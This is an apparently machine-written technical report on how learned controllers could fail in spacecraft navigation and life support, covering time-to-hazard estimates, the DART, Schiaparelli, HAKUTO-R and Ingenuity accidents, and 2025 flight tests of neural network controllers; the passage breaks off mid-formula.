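# Failure Modes of Learned Controllers in Spacecraft Life Support and Navigation

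## What these controllers do and how fast an error becomes dangerous

A learned controller is a control system in which a trained model, usually a neural network, produces commands or the estimates they depend on. On a spacecraft, such a model could steer a docking approach, throttle a landing engine, or run the equipment that keeps cabin air breathable. Conventional software does nearly all of this work today, using rules and equations that engineers write and can inspect. A trained model learns from examples or from trial and error in a simulator, so an engineer can't tell much from its code about how it will behave in an untested situation.

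This report covers two groups of spacecraft functions. Guidance, navigation and control (GNC) moves the vehicle, and the environmental control and life support system (ECLSS) maintains the cabin's air, pressure, temperature and water. Specialists from NASA, the European Space Agency and French and German institutes wrote *Looking to the Future* (2024) as the Inter-Agency GNC V&V Working Group. The paper, on how to check GNC systems before launch, divides GNC into computing the ideal trajectory (guidance), determining the actual one (navigation) and executing the ideal one (control). Both GNC and ECLSS repeatedly measure, estimate, decide and act, but they differ enormously in how long a wrong command can stand before it does harm.

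### One cycle of a docking approach

Hinkel's *Rendezvous and Docking Strategy for Crewed Segment of the Asteroid Redirect Mission* describes the sensors and software planned for Orion, NASA's crew capsule for flights beyond Earth orbit, on a mission that NASA later dropped. A lidar, which measures distance with reflected laser light, produces 30 range and intensity images a second. A vision processor finds the bright spots where reflectors on the target vehicle return the light, identifies each reflector by its distances from the others, and computes the target's relative position and orientation, a calculation called pose estimation.

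The pose goes to a navigation filter, a program that blends each new measurement with a prediction from the laws of motion. The filter produces the state estimate, the computer's current best figure for the craft's position, velocity and orientation. Orion's relative navigation filter tracks 23 quantities, including the position and velocity of both vehicles and the slowly drifting sensor biases. According to Whiteaker, Reszka and colleagues (2022), the docking camera also supplies bearing angles to possible docking targets, and the crew use it to watch the approach.

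Guidance then compares the estimate with the planned approach, and control fires thrusters to remove the difference. In Hinkel's plan, Orion starts down the docking axis at 660 metres, closing at 0.3 metres a second, and slows as it gets closer. It stops at 10 metres for a last check of its systems, then moves in at 0.075 metres a second. Orion's GNC manager explains in Lockheed Martin's *Docking Orion* that if either vehicle drifts, Orion has to work out again where both vehicles are and fire its thrusters to get back into place.

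The docking mechanism handles the last few centimetres of the approach. NASA's *IDSS IDD Revision F* (2022), the interface document for the international docking standard, requires the approaching craft to align itself within a "capture envelope". Latches then join the two vehicles and damp their relative motion (soft capture), after which hooks pull the joint tight and seal the tunnel (hard capture). The mechanism can correct a small misalignment, but not a navigation error that brings the craft in outside the envelope.

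### The same cycle in cabin air

Carbon dioxide removal follows the same steps more slowly. A sensor measures the gas's partial pressure, the part of the cabin pressure due to carbon dioxide. Software compares the reading with a set point and adjusts the removal equipment. On the International Space Station (ISS), that equipment passes air through beds of zeolite, a mineral that adsorbs carbon dioxide. While one bed collects the gas, heat and vacuum remove it from another. The controller sets when the beds swap and how hard the heaters and fans run.

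Very ordinary methods suffice for this. Jones (2019), in *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support*, lists timed sequences, on/off switching of the kind found in a home thermostat, and the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. If e is the gap between the reading and the set point, a PID controller computes

command = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

so that it responds to the present error, to the accumulated past error and to the rate at which the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants and can predict from them whether the loop will settle or oscillate. Above the individual loops a supervisory controller may change the set points to suit the system as a whole. NASA had wanted such a supervisor since the 1960s, but in 2019, by Jones's account, the ISS still ran conventional low-level controllers for each processor.

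### Where a trained model can sit

A trained model can estimate a target's pose from a camera image, and ordinary guidance software then uses the estimate as it would use a lidar measurement. A trained model can also choose commands based on observations, in which case it is called a policy. *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (2026) describes a docking framework, still at the laboratory stage, that combines a network for optical navigation with a guidance policy trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial, error and numerical reward. This kind of policy sends a desired position or velocity to a conventional controller, which tracks it, so the policy never commands the thrusters directly. This separation offers some protection, but the controller will still accurately track a target that the policy has chosen badly.

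*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes two- and three-dimensional benchmark problems for reinforcement learning in docking, with a speed limit that depends on the distance to the target. A conventional designer would write that limit into the guidance law, but a learned policy has to be trained to stay within it, or other software has to enforce it.

In the remaining role, advice and diagnosis, the model reads sensor data and names the component that has probably failed, and a person or a conventional program acts on the answer. Most of the recent interest in using models for life support is in this role. Jones describes a 2018 design study in which UTC Aerospace Systems compared seven techniques for isolating faults and preferred Bayesian networks, which are graphs that link causes and symptoms by probabilities. A model that only advises is not strictly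 a learned controller, since it doesn't issue the command, but a wrong diagnosis can cause the same harm as a wrong command. Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues note in *Fault Management Metrics* that blaming the wrong component triggers the wrong response while the real failure continues to spread.

The case for learned controllers is strongest in guidance. *Optimality principles in spacecraft neural guidance and control* (Izzo, Blazquez and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice, in which engineers compute the best trajectory on the ground, upload it, and leave the onboard controller to correct any deviation. This method has a long record of success, but it is inefficient. After a disturbance, the best route to the destination may not lead back to the old path, and a large disturbance can force engineers to prepare a new plan on the ground. A spacecraft could instead solve the optimisation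 problem again at every step, an approach known as model predictive control, but slow flight computers and unreliable numerical solvers have limited its use.

A network moves the heavy computation to the ground. Let x be the state of the spacecraft, p the parameters of its task, and u* the best command. Training produces a network N such that

u*(x, p) = N(x, p) + ε

where ε is the error that remains. On board, the computer only has to evaluate N. In drone experiments that Izzo and colleagues review, a network with three hidden layers of 120 neurons ran 450 times a second on a processor much like one aboard a European test satellite.

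The outcome then depends on the size of ε and on where it has been measured. Engineers can train N on solved examples (behavioural cloning), but most of the spacecraft studies in the review had too few examples to cover the states a vehicle might reach. Reinforcement learning copes better with noise and uncertainty, but its designers must devise a reward, and it is often unclear what goal that reward encodes. Izzo and colleagues, who work on these networks, describe the field as being in its infancy. The networks have flown only in a few short tests.

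The argument is weaker for life support. Jones reports simulations from 2004 in which reinforcement learning found non-obvious strategies for prolonging a mission and beat an expert-designed controller. But a 2003 analysis he co-wrote concluded that simple methods control life support adequately, and that advanced ones add complexity without a demonstrated gain in reliability. The argument could become stronger with tighter recycling and smaller storage tanks, which would leave less slack in the system and, Jones expects, require more capable control.

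### Four sources of wrong commands

A **hardware fault** is a physical defect or disturbance in the equipment. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the fault, such as a damaged circuit trace, from the error it produces, such as flipped bits in memory. In a learned controller, the flipped bit may belong to one of the network's weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts. The network would still issue commands at the normal rate and in the normal format, but it would calculate them using a wrong number.

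**Distribution shift** is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it encounters in use. In one set of drone flights that Izzo and colleagues describe, the simulator had omitted some of the turning forces on the real aircraft, and the drone dived and overshot its target. This mismatch is also an example of the simulation-to-reality gap. A single unusual input can cause trouble too, such as a docking image half filled with sun glare, which would be an out-of-distribution input for a network trained on clean pictures. Feedback makes the problem worse for a controller than for a network that only labels photographs. A poor command moves the vehicle to a state further from the training examples, where the next command is likely to be even worse, and the loop can become unstable.

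**Model drift** is a gradual loss of accuracy as equipment, sensors or surroundings change. For example, a model that has learned how quickly a fresh zeolite bed takes up carbon dioxide will overestimate the removal rate by a little more each month as the bed ages, without any sudden failure.

An **adversarial input** is one that someone has deliberately altered to make the model err. An attacker might paint a pattern on the target vehicle, or change pixel values between the camera and the computer, so that the estimated pose shifts by a metre while the picture still looks normal to the crew.

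Redundancy, the traditional protection in crewed spacecraft, can correct a flipped bit in one of three voting computers because the other two outvote it. It doesn't help when three copies of the same network receive the same glare-affected image, because all three will output the same wrong pose. Hodson and colleagues use the term common-cause failure for cases in which one event or design defect defeats several supposedly independent units, and identical networks are an obvious candidate.

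### Time to hazard

How much these errors matter depends on how quickly they become dangerous. Time to hazard is the time from the start of an error until no available action can prevent harm. Hodson and colleagues use a related term, "time to effect", for the interval between a failure and its impact on the system or crew. Time to hazard is usually shorter, because an action that begins at the moment of impact comes too late. Johnson and colleagues describe a race between the effects of a failure and the response to it, in which the response includes detection, diagnosis and decision as well as the action itself.

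**Carbon dioxide.** If carbon dioxide removal stops completely in a sealed cabin, four people who each produce 1 kilogram a day, a round figure for ordinary activity, add 167 grams, or 3.8 moles, an hour. In a cabin of 100 cubic metres at 22 °C, the ideal gas law, Δp = nRT/V, gives a rise of 93 pascals, or 0.7 mmHg, an hour. A cabin that starts at 2 mmHg therefore takes eight hours to reach 7.6 mmHg, which is 1 per cent of sea-level atmospheric pressure. In a cabin of 10 cubic metres, the same rise takes 48 minutes. Jones describes the same effect of volume in a crewed chamber test in 1966, in which the chamber acted as a large buffer for oxygen, carbon dioxide and humidity and so reduced the need for close control.

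**Leaks.** Air escaping into vacuum reaches the speed of sound at the narrowest part of the hole, so the outflow depends only on the size of the hole and the condition of the air inside. Cabin pressure then decays as

p(t) = p₀·e^(−t/τ), with τ = V/(kA)

where V is the cabin volume, A the area of the hole and k a constant for the gas. For air at 20 °C, k is 0.58 times the speed of sound, or about 200 metres a second. A hole of 1 square centimetre in a cabin of 100 cubic metres gives a time constant τ of 5,000 seconds, about 83 minutes. A hole of 3 square centimetres in a capsule of 4 cubic metres gives 67 seconds.

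After one time constant only 37 per cent of the pressure is left, so the crew have less time than τ suggests. The pressure falls to half its sea-level value, roughly what a climber breathes at 5,500 metres, after 0.69τ, which is 58 minutes in the large cabin and 46 seconds in the capsule. If the large cabin's crew need 15 minutes to find the leaking compartment and shut it off, they must start within 43 minutes to keep the pressure above half. In the capsule, a repair that takes a minute is too slow even if it begins at once. The formula assumes a clean-edged hole, constant air temperature and no reserve air. A ragged hole would slow the loss, and the cooling of fast-expanding air would speed it up at first, but neither effect is large enough to change the timescale from seconds to hours.

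**Docking.** At Hinkel's planned speed, a craft takes 133 seconds to travel from the 10-metre hold to contact. If a wrong command keeps the thrusters pushing it towards the target at 0.02 metres per second squared, about what 500 newtons gives a 25-tonne craft, it makes contact after 28 seconds at more than eight times the planned speed. Thrusters of equal strength can stop it short only if they reverse within about 19 seconds. Hodson and colleagues give a comparable figure in a sample hazard table, where an attitude control malfunction during docking leads to a collision and the loss of the crew in under a minute.

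**Landing.** A lander 180 metres up, descending at 30 metres a second, needs 30²/(2 × 3) = 150 metres to stop if its engine can slow it by at most 3 metres per second squared. If a faulty command holds its speed constant instead of braking, the lander uses up the spare 30 metres in one second. After that, the engine can't stop it before it hits the ground, even though impact is still five seconds away at that speed.

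A radio signal from Earth takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. Getting help from Earth takes twice that long, plus the time people need to work out a reply.

| Case | Assumptions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide removal stops | Four people, 100 m³, from 2 to 7.6 mmHg | 8 hours |
| Carbon dioxide removal stops, small cabin | Four people, 10 m³, same rise | 48 minutes |
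| Small leak, large cabin | 1 cm², 100 m³, to half pressure | 58 minutes |
| Larger leak, small capsule | 3 cm², 4 m³, to half pressure | 46 seconds |
| Thrusters stuck on near the target | 10 m away, 0.02 m/s², last moment to reverse | 19 seconds |
| Landing engine fails to brake | 180 m up, 30 m/s, last moment to brake | 1 second |
| Signal to the Moon and back | Light time only | 2.6 seconds |
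| Signal to Mars and back | Light time only | 6 to 45 minutes |

Much of life support therefore allows hours, enough for a crew to investigate and for people on Earth to advise them, even at Mars. Sudden pressure loss, landing and close approach may allow only seconds. A Mars landing takes around seven minutes from the top of the atmosphere to the ground, so even with the planets at their closest, a response from Earth to a problem at the start would arrive as the landing was ending. The Inter-Agency GNC V&V Working Group accepts that the vehicle may have to make decisions without human intervention when they are needed faster than communications allow. NASA's rules for crewed spacecraft, as Hodson and colleagues summarise them, require any function whose loss could be catastrophic to be able to run autonomously. They also require that people can monitor and control the system where this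 is needed to prevent a catastrophe. In the docking example, people would have 19 seconds to respond, during which the lidar would deliver 570 images. Designers therefore look to automatic monitors and fallback controllers for the fast cases.

Even a slow failure can leave the crew little time to respond, because the time limit runs from the error rather than the alarm. If the carbon dioxide scrubber stops and the sensor is working, the crew have most of their eight hours. But if a trained model estimates the carbon dioxide level and its estimate has drifted low, those hours can pass while every display reads normal.

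## Accident reports on conventional autonomous navigation

The best-documented cases of a spacecraft acting on a false state estimate come from navigation, and all of them involve conventional software. Official investigators have reconstructed four: NASA's DART rendezvous in 2005, the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli Mars lander in 2016, the first HAKUTO-R lunar landing by the Japanese company ispace in 2023, and the last flight of NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity in January 2024. None of these vehicles carried a crew or had a trained network in its control loop. The investigations explain how a closed loop turns a bad estimate into a bad command, but we can't tell from them how often a learned controller would do so, or even how often conventional ones do, because investigators write up crashes and not successful landings and dockings.

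For a single quantity such as altitude, a navigation filter blends prediction and measurement by the rule

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

where K, the gain, lies between 0 and 1. A low gain keeps the estimate close to the prediction, and a high gain moves it towards the sensor reading. Many filters also have a gate, a rule that discards any measurement too far from the prediction. In setting the gain and the gate, engineers decide before launch whether the sensor or the prediction is more likely to be wrong.

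### DART's collision avoidance used the faulty estimate

NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, unrelated to the later asteroid mission of the same name) on 15 April 2005 to approach a military satellite, MUBLCOM, and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. Less than 11 hours later, DART hit the satellite. Both craft stayed in orbit, and MUBLCOM resumed operation after an automatic reset, but DART had met none of its 14 requirements for close-range flight.

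NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* traces the collision to a disagreement between estimated and measured position that was large enough to trigger a software reset. The reset restarted the estimate from the main GPS receiver's readings, including a velocity that was wrong by about 0.6 metres a second. The new estimate drifted away from the measurements until the software reset it again, and this cycle repeated about every three minutes for the rest of the mission. Each false position set off more thruster firings, so DART used fuel much faster than planned.

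A better-tuned filter would have absorbed the velocity error. Engineers had lowered the gain late in development, after they corrected a units mistake in a simulation, and under pressure to keep the launch date they didn't test the change on the flight hardware. A simplified filter that corrects only position shows the effect. If the velocity is wrong by b and measurements arrive every Δt seconds, the disagreement between prediction and measurement settles at

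b·Δt / K

With one measurement a second and an error of 0.6 metres a second, the disagreement is 6 metres for a gain of 0.1 and 60 metres for a gain of 0.01. These gains are illustrative, not DART's. If the gain is low enough, the disagreement always reaches the reset limit and the cycle never ends. The investigation board found from preflight test data that DART's original, higher gain would have broken the cycle.

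Simulations before launch had not revealed the problem because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly. Most of the team thought the navigation software ignored the receiver's velocity output, so the people who tested and modelled the receiver saw no need to correct its known bias.

The next failure was a missed waypoint. Close to the satellite, DART was supposed to switch from GPS to a sensor that bounced laser light off reflectors on the satellite. The sensor would give only direction until DART passed through the waypoint, an imaginary sphere 6.3 metres in radius and 200 metres behind the satellite, and would then give distance as well. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. From then on, it had increasingly accurate data on the satellite's direction but no accurate data on its distance, so it steered straight at the satellite.

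DART had collision avoidance logic, but it relied on the same navigation data as the guidance. The logic activated 83 seconds before impact. If DART was already closing at its final speed of 1.5 metres a second, it had about 125 metres left, and a deceleration of less than 0.01 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. But at impact, the navigation system estimated that DART was 130 metres from the satellite and moving away at 0.3 metres a second. Avoidance commands based on those estimates could not prevent the collision.

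DART is a clear example of common-cause failure, because one bad estimate disabled both the guidance and its safeguard. The board recommended that future rendezvous craft carry collision sensing completely independent of their main navigation sensors. It also criticised the project's fault analysis, which had considered the total loss of navigation components but not partial degradation, such as a small constant error in a GPS receiver. Scott Croomes, who chaired the board, told reporters that there was no single cause and that removing any one of the errors would have prevented the failure (SpaceNews, 2006).

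### Two landers with working altimeters

While DART's filter gave too little weight to accurate position readings, HAKUTO-R's eventually ignored accurate altitude readings altogether. On 26 April 2023, the lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres above the Moon. According to ispace's (2023) reconstruction from flight data, it passed over the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres and the measured altitude rose sharply as a result. The difference between the measured and estimated altitudes exceeded the software's limit, so the software classed the reading as a sensor fault and ignored the altimeter from then on.

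Mehta's *Moon Monday #129*, which describes ispace's media briefing, confirms that the lander's laser rangefinder correctly reported the change in elevation. ispace had included a filter to keep the lander stable if the altimeter broke, but the filter could not distinguish a broken altimeter from a cliff. The news report *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater* wrongly attributes the confusion to the altitude sensor.

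A gate like this one doesn't easily recover from rejecting a true reading. The estimate goes uncorrected, so the next true reading is just as far from it and the gate rejects that too. The lander completed its braking sequence and slowed to less than 1 metre a second when its estimated altitude was zero and its true altitude was about 5 kilometres. The drop at the rim accounts for about 3 kilometres of that error. ispace doesn't explain the rest, though an uncorrected estimate can be expected to drift. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then probably fell. A fall from the full 5 kilometres in lunar gravity would take 79 seconds and end at 127 metres a second.

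ispace had changed the landing site after the critical design review, the formal check of the detailed design, in February 2021. It ran many landing simulations, but they did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. The crater rim was a permanent feature of the Moon, so the lander met conditions that were untested but not unforeseeable.

Schiaparelli's software also detected a conflict between a working altimeter and a false estimate, in this case of the lander's attitude, or orientation. Its designers had chosen the opposite response, accepting the altimeter data, but the lander still crashed. In *ExoMars 2016*, Tolker-Nielsen (2017) summarises the findings of the inquiry board he chaired as ESA's inspector general. The software calculated the lander's attitude by adding up the turning rates measured by an inertial measurement unit (IMU).

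ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) reports that the parachute opened at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 kilometres an hour. When it opened, the craft swung faster than the IMU could measure, and the unit flagged its readings as saturated. While the flag was up, the software assumed the craft was turning constantly at the maximum measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth. By the end, the software's attitude estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees and had the craft almost upside down.

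The team believed that the flag lasted 15 milliseconds, but no one had measured its duration when the unit was delivered. At 150 degrees a second, a rate that preflight simulations had shown to be possible, the error would grow by about 2 degrees in 15 milliseconds and by 165 degrees in 1.1 seconds.

| Time on 19 October 2016 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | Parachute deploys; the IMU saturates about a second later |
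| 14:46:03 | Front heat shield separates |
| 14:46:19 | Radar altimeter switches on |
| 14:46:46 | Software accepts the radar data despite the conflict |
| 14:46:49 | Parachute and back shell separate |
| 14:46:51 | Thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | Thrusters stop, about 3.7 kilometres up |
| 14:47:28 | Impact at about 150 metres a second |

The attitude error did no harm for almost a minute, until the software needed it to interpret the radar. The radar measured the distance r to the ground along its beam, and the software converted this to altitude using the estimated angle θ between the beam and the vertical:

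h = r·cos θ

The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 kilometres becomes an altitude of minus 3.6 kilometres. The software's check of the radar data against the inertial data failed for more than five seconds. It then used the radar data anyway, because the designers had reasoned that the craft couldn't land without radar. It also kept the false attitude and had no rule to reject a negative altitude.

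An altitude below the release limit made the software drop the parachute. The rule for stopping the thrusters depended on the craft's energy, which per kilogram is roughly

E = g·h + v²/2

In Martian gravity of 3.7 metres per second squared, the false altitude contributes about −13,000 joules per kilogram to the total energy. The kinetic term, v²/2, is only 11,250 joules per kilogram even at the eventual impact speed, so the total was already below the cut-off. The thrusters ran for 3 seconds instead of the expected 30 given in ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.

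The inquiry also asked why nobody had expected the IMU to saturate. ESA's team had relied on Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a simulation many times with randomly varied conditions. The parachute model left out how a canopy's area pulses at supersonic speed, and the board concluded that this effect alone could explain the violent swinging. NASA's more detailed model produced many cases above the IMU's limit. Tolker-Nielsen points out that Monte Carlo results become meaningless if one of the underlying models is not representative, no matter how many simulations are run.

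The board proposed several checks that would have exposed the error. Altitude can't be negative, for instance, and a craft whose radar receives echoes from the ground can't be pointing that radar at the sky. The board thought the craft might still have landed safely with the equipment it carried, using the radar to help work out which way was down.

Another of its proposals, a limit on sudden changes in altitude, looks less safe after HAKUTO-R. Schiaparelli's calculated altitude went from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within a second, and a limit would have caught that. But a similar rule made HAKUTO-R shut out its altimeter. A jump of 3 kilometres is unusual but, unlike a negative height above the ground, it is possible, so a check that rejects all such jumps will sometimes discard the only correct reading on board. Both teams had also assumed that any conflict between the altimeter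 and the navigation estimate would be the altimeter's fault, and neither design included a check on the estimate when the two disagreed.

### Ingenuity over featureless sand

Ingenuity's filter, by contrast, had too little information to accept or reject. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed (2025)* describes a Kalman filter, a standard type that sets its gain from the expected errors of the prediction and the sensors. It combined data from an IMU, an altimeter and a downward-looking camera. JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) explains that the camera system tracked rocks and ridges from one image to the next. If a helicopter is flying level at height h and a feature below it shifts by an angle Δφ in time Δt, the helicopter's ground speed is about h·Δφ/Δt. The method needs features to track and ground flat enough for one height to apply to all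 of them.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had designed the Ingenuity helicopter's navigation system for pebbly, level ground and up to five flights. Ingenuity flew 72 times, and by the end it was flying over steep, nearly bare sand ripples. Ingenuity's chief engineer, Travis Brown, said at a briefing reported by SpaceNews that the navigation system was starting to struggle on Flight 70. On Flight 71 the trouble triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres a second, five times the speed it was designed for, but had no apparent damage.

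Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to check the helicopter and look around. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter climbed to 12 metres and began to descend after 19 seconds. At around 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and out of contact.

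Without good images, a filter has to get horizontal velocity mainly from the accelerometers, and a small tilt error is enough to spoil the result. If the estimated attitude is wrong by an angle θ, part of gravity looks like sideways acceleration, and the velocity error after t seconds is

Δv = g·sin θ·t

In Martian gravity, a tilt error of 0.6 degrees over the last 12 seconds of the flight would produce a velocity error of 0.5 metres a second, the maximum sideways speed the landing gear was designed to accept. A tilt error of 3.2 degrees would produce a velocity error of 2.5 metres a second. A helicopter with such an error can drift sideways while its estimate shows it coming straight down.

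Of several scenarios, JPL considers it most likely that the helicopter landed on the slope of a ripple while moving sideways at high speed, and tipped so abruptly that its spinning blades broke. The investigators had only limited telemetry and later photographs, and could not rule out that fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 had broken the blades just before touchdown. A navigation error is still the best-supported initial cause, given the marks in the sand and the loss of visual tracking.

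On Flight 71 the software detected the trouble and responded by landing, the obvious fallback for a helicopter. But a safe landing required a good velocity estimate, which the software could not produce over bare sand. The fallback and normal flight therefore had a common cause of failure, as did DART's guidance and collision avoidance.

On Flight 6, in May 2021, the system lost a single camera image after 54 seconds, and every later image had the wrong timestamp. According to NASA, the filter then kept correcting errors that didn't exist. The helicopter landed safely because its software stops using the camera just before touchdown, a choice JPL had made out of concern about dust, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly*. Flying briefly without images helped on Flight 6 because the images were misleading, but the lack of usable images during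 the descent was the likely cause of the Flight 72 crash.

Some of these limits have conventional remedies. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry (2024)* presents a method for a proposed larger Mars helicopter. The method does not assume that the ground is flat, which would help over cliffs and craters, but it still depends on a camera.

### Which of these faults a trained network would share

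The same common-cause failures would occur with a learned estimator. A collision monitor that takes its distance from the main estimate is wrong whenever that estimate is wrong, whether a Kalman filter or a neural network produced it. Replacing the filter with a more accurate network would make these errors rarer, but the monitor would still need a separate source of information to be independent.

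A network would also inherit its simulator's errors, and could do worse than conventional software as a result. In DART's simulator the GPS receiver reported velocity without error, so a network trained there could have learned to rely on that reading completely. One trained in Schiaparelli's simulator would never have encountered a pulsing canopy. The conventional designers used the same flawed simulators, but mainly to tune and test rules they had written from physics, whereas a network would have learned its behaviour from the simulator.

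The HAKUTO-R accident is the best argument for learning. Training data from landings over varied terrain would include many crater rims, and a model could learn from them that a sudden jump in altitude, followed by steady readings at the new level, usually means a cliff and not a broken sensor. An engineer could write a similar rule by hand, but would first have to think of the situation, whereas broad training data can cover situations that nobody has listed. This advantage would depend on the terrain in the training set, and ispace's simulations did not cover terrain adequately. If the landing site changed, a network might need new training as well as new tests.

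A learned controller might have avoided this particular problem on DART, because a policy that responds continuously to position doesn't need a 6.3-metre sphere to trigger a distance measurement. But it might have learned an equally sharp boundary of its own, which engineers would find harder to spot than a line of code.

A network might have helped Ingenuity by picking up faint texture in the sand that the original feature tracker missed, but no method can recover motion from an image that contains no trace of it. Laboratory tests are needed to determine how well networks handle unfamiliar images, because none of the four accidents can settle this.

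The engineering advice drawn from such failures also applies to networks. In *Best Practices for the Design, Development, and Operation*, Dennehy (2023) advises NASA's engineers not to assume that past success will carry over to a new mission, to have models independently validated, and to test a system as it will fly. DART's designers reused an approach from the Pegasus rocket, which followed a fixed, timed sequence of commands. This approach worked for a launcher but could not adapt to surprises near another spacecraft. Engineers could make the same mistake by assuming that a network that performed well on one vehicle will also do so on the next.

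Testing a network thoroughly is harder, though. The Inter-Agency GNC V&V Working Group notes that the usual stability margins, which measure how much error a control loop can tolerate before becoming unstable, don't hold for systems that adapt in flight, and that no standard measures have replaced them. A network with fixed weights doesn't change during the mission, but it is still nonlinear, so a margin calculated near one operating point is a poor guide to its behaviour far from that point.

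A learned controller would also need a different kind of repair. Investigators could point to DART's gain, Schiaparelli's saturation flag and HAKUTO-R's altitude filter, and a programmer could change each one and check the effect. Even the small drone network that Izzo and colleagues describe has 28,800 weights between its hidden layers alone, and a fault need not lie in any single weight. Engineers would probably have to retrain the network on the conditions in which it failed, then retest it in the situations it used to handle well.

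## Flight tests of neural networks in control of spacecraft

Trained networks have controlled real hardware in space only briefly, and most of the published detail comes from two tests in 2025. In May, a network moved a small robot around inside the International Space Station for about seven minutes, and in October, another turned a small satellite to a commanded orientation. Both teams trained their networks entirely in simulation, so the flights directly tested whether such training carries over to orbit. A wrong command would have done little damage in either test.

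### A free-flying robot inside the space station

The US Naval Research Laboratory ran the first test, APIARY, on Astrobee, a 30-centimetre cube-shaped NASA robot that moves around the station using electric fans. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) explain in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* that the policy replaced one block of the robot's software. Astrobee's existing navigation software still calculated the robot's position. The policy received the robot's velocity, turning rate, and remaining distance and angle to the goal. It produced a force and a torque, which the existing software converted into fan commands.

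Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, describe the training. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm with two networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow. After each batch of trials, PPO adjusts the actor to increase the average of

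min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A)

where A is the amount by which an action did better than the critic predicted, and ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Clipping ρ removes the incentive to change the policy much in a single step, so a few lucky trials can't overturn what it has already learned. The actor had only two hidden layers of 64 neurons, because it had to fit into less than 1 megabyte of memory on one of Astrobee's computers.

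For position, the reward was proportional to

1 − tanh(d/d₀)

where d is the distance to the goal and d₀ is Astrobee's normal tolerance of 10 centimetres. A robot 10 centimetres from the goal earns 24 per cent of the maximum, but a robot half a metre away earns less than 0.01 per cent. An untrained robot that starts at that distance therefore gets almost no indication of which way to go.

That probably explains why graded training, known as a curriculum, made such a difference. At the first of 22 levels, the goal was always in the same place, half a metre away, and the robot didn't have to turn. Each of 10,000 simulated robots moved up a level once it had kept its reward above a threshold for 16 seconds. Higher levels varied the goal's orientation, its position by up to 1.5 metres along each axis, and the robot's 9.1-kilogram mass by up to 1.5 kilograms. The team varied the mass because they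 didn't know whether the robot would carry a payload on the day of the test.

Stewart and colleagues then tested each policy on 10 sets of 10,000 simulated tasks, counting a success if the robot came within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of the goal. The policy that later flew succeeded in 92.0 per cent of tasks, and one trained without the curriculum succeeded in 9.8 per cent. A third policy, trained with much larger changes in mass from the start, reached 95.4 per cent but never ran on hardware. The policy that flew failed about one task in 12, even though it was tested in the simulator where it had trained and on goals that varied less than those in the final levels of its training.

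Stewart and colleagues also compared the policy directly with the robot's conventional controller in a second simulator, which NASA uses to check Astrobee software. Each had to undock the robot by moving it half a metre. The conventional controller finished closer to the goal, while the policy overshot slightly, drifted sideways and turned when it should have held its orientation. When Stewart and colleagues took 7 kilograms off the simulated robot, the conventional controller oscillated on its way to the goal, and the two performed about equally well. Chapin and colleagues propose that the benefit of a policy is the robustness it gains from training across many simulated variations. In this test, that training only enabled the policy to match a conventional controller that already tolerated changes in mass quite well.

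The team next tested the policy in NASA's Granite Lab, where an identical Astrobee floats on air bearings over a polished table 2 metres square. The robot can slide and rotate there but can't rise or tip. It moved 30 centimetres as commanded, again with some sideways drift and rotation, and undocked with and without a robotic arm attached.

The flight took place on 27 May 2025. In about seven minutes the robot undocked, turned 20 degrees and back, moved half a metre, lined up with its dock, failed to dock, lined up again and docked. When undocking, it stopped short of its half-metre target but within tolerance, whereas in simulation it had slightly overshot. The tolerance was 10 centimetres and 20 degrees, which is generous for movements of half a metre and turns of 20 degrees. Chapin and colleagues conclude that the policy was less accurate than the conventional controller, but they compared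 the flight with an idealised simulation of that controller, not with a second flight.

During the failed docking, the robot's error detection software registered a position error above the limit set for the policy. The software switched to the conventional controller, which held the robot in place, and a human operator then ordered another attempt. That attempt succeeded even though the robot had lost its signal by then.

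Chapin and colleagues suspect that the station's motion caused an error in the robot's position estimate, but they could not determine the cause of the failure from their data. If they are right, the policy may have responded appropriately to a bad state estimate. The conventional controller relied on the same position software, so it was not the kind of independent safeguard that DART's investigators asked for. However, its task was much easier than docking, and the cabin air would have slowed a drifting robot anyway.

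### A policy for turning a satellite

The second test took place in open space, on InnoCube, a satellite weighing 4.2 kilograms that universities in Würzburg and Berlin built and that launched on 14 January 2025. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, describe a policy that controls the satellite's attitude through three reaction wheels, one for each axis. When a motor spins a wheel one way, the satellite turns the other way. If both start at rest, a wheel speed Ω produces a satellite turning rate of

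ω = −(J/I)·Ω

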